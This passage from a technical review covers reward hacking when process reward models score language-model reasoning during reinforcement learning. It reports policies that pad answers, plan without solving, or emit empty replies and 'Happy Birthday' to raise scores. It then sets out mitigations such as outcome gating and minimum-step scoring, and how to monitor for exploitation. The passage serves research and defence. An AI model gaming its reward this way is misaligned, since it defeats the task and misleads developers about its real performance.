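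*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a similar pattern when training combines a main reward with an easier auxiliary reward. The policy learns the auxiliary reward faster, so the true reward rises and then falls. The paper recommends anchoring training on the trusted reward.

### Letting the outcome check decide first

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits use of the PRM by prompt instead of by time. If a trusted check of the final answer passes some answers in a GRPO group and fails others, training uses only that check. If every answer fails, the check gives GRPO no training signal, so training uses the PRM's step scores instead. If every answer passes, training does not use the PRM.

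When the PRM is active, the method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of PRM step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| The same PRM after PRISM training | 42.5% | 15.8% |
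| Product of PRM step scores, gated | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The gate removed nearly all the damage from using the PRM as a reward. The PRISM row comes from the earlier paper, whose baseline matches the second row on all six benchmarks, so both papers probably report the same baseline run. If so, PRISM also reduced the damage, but its policy still scored far below one trained on outcomes alone.

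VeriGate's advantage over ordinary outcome training is smaller than its headline figure of about 20% suggests. That figure averages the relative gains on six benchmarks, including 83.5% on one where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points, from 24.8% to 27.8%.

The gate also leaves the PRM with a lot of influence. Before training, every sampled answer failed on 45.6% of prompts in the MATH dataset and on 82.9% in a harder dataset. The outcome check can't correct the PRM on those prompts, and the paper's plots show that PRM scores match correctness less well on harder problems. Subtracting the group average removes leniency that is the same for every step, but a wrong step that the PRM overrates still gets too much credit.

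### Scoring an answer by its weakest step

Summing step scores rewards the policy for padding its answers. Suppose an answer has two sound steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong step that scores 0.2. The scores sum to 2.0 and their mean is 0.67. Adding four empty restatements that score 0.9 each raises the sum to 5.6 and the mean to 0.80, but the minimum stays at 0.2.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing step scores with taking their minimum during training. Their method, PURE, multiplies each step score r_i by a weight proportional to exp(−r_i / T). When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest-scoring step, so the total is close to the minimum.

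With ordinary sums, the training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. The PRM scored planning steps higher than steps that carried out the work, and the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps and reached an average accuracy of 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on correct final answers.

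At step 270, however, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had begun to give empty answers or replies such as "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so its scores could not reflect the fact that no solution was coming.

Taking the minimum step score itself favours short answers, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. If a PRM rejects each correct step with an independent probability of 4.6%, a fully correct answer avoids any rejection 79% of the time with five steps but only 24% of the time with thirty. At PRISM's rate of 12.7%, a thirty-step answer avoids rejection about 2% of the time. The minimum also can't correct for overcrediting, since a wrong step with a high score doesn't lower it.

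Cheng and colleagues stabilised training by adding correct final answers for a tenth of the problems. Average accuracy reached 53.3%, but nearly all of the improvement over the process reward model alone came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The steadier training curve is therefore better evidence than the average accuracy that adding the answers helped.

Later results vary with the PRM and the policy. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions without using the correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 74.0% when the reward was the minimum step score, but when it was the mean, the PRM's reward reached its ceiling while accuracy fell. The researchers also gave zero reward to any response without a readable final answer, which would block the empty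 replies that Cheng and colleagues saw.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with two kinds of PRM, one trained without step labels and one trained on labelled steps. Two mathematics models completed training with the first kind and showed no sign of exploitation. The larger of the two quickly exploited the second kind, and a general-purpose Qwen model exploited both.

### Checking the PRM while training runs

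A PRM's benchmark error rate is measured on solutions that didn't come from the model being trained. To check the PRM during training, a developer can sample answers from the current checkpoint, have the reference label each step, and calculate how many of the wrong steps the PRM accepts. The acceptance threshold must stay the same throughout. In tasks like the access decisions described earlier, a program may be able to supply exact labels.

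Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 47% to 57% takes about 390 wrong steps per checkpoint, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before. If a fifth of all steps are wrong, that means labelling about 1,900 steps. Steps from the same answer are not independent, so the number needed is higher.

The rate can also rise without a new exploit. Suppose 100 answers contain 100 wrong steps, and the PRM accepts 69 of them. If training eliminates the 31 rejected steps, the rate rises from 69% to 100%, although the number of accepted wrong steps hasn't changed. Developers should therefore log accepted wrong steps per answer alongside the rate. An increase in both is much stronger evidence that the policy is exploiting the PRM than an increase in the rate alone.

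If a program can check final answers, the developer can easily measure how often the PRM scores a wrong answer above a correct one to the same prompt. This comparison only works on prompts with both correct and wrong answers, so the developer should also track the share of wrong answers with high PRM scores across all prompts. Cheng and colleagues logged the correctness of final answers even in runs that didn't train on it, which let them see the exploitation at step 270. But Uesato and colleagues showed that a solution with a correct final answer can contain faulty reasoning, so agreement with final-answer correctness can't replace step labels.

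A second PRM can help when there are no outcome labels. Agrawal, Liu and Huang scored their trained policies' answers with both the training PRM and Math-Shepherd's PRM. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the training PRM and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's, a clear sign that it had learned what the training PRM scores highly. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But both policies gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, so VeriGate's higher score from Math-Shepherd's PRM didn't mean more correct answers.

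In the video-editing study, the number of turns and the share of unfinished attempts would have revealed the problem. Step labels probably would not have, because each inspection of a clip could deserve its score. These statistics take almost no compute, so a developer can record them at every update. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the answer checker first accepted long, repetitive answers at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365, so a check every 50 steps would probably have missed the warning.
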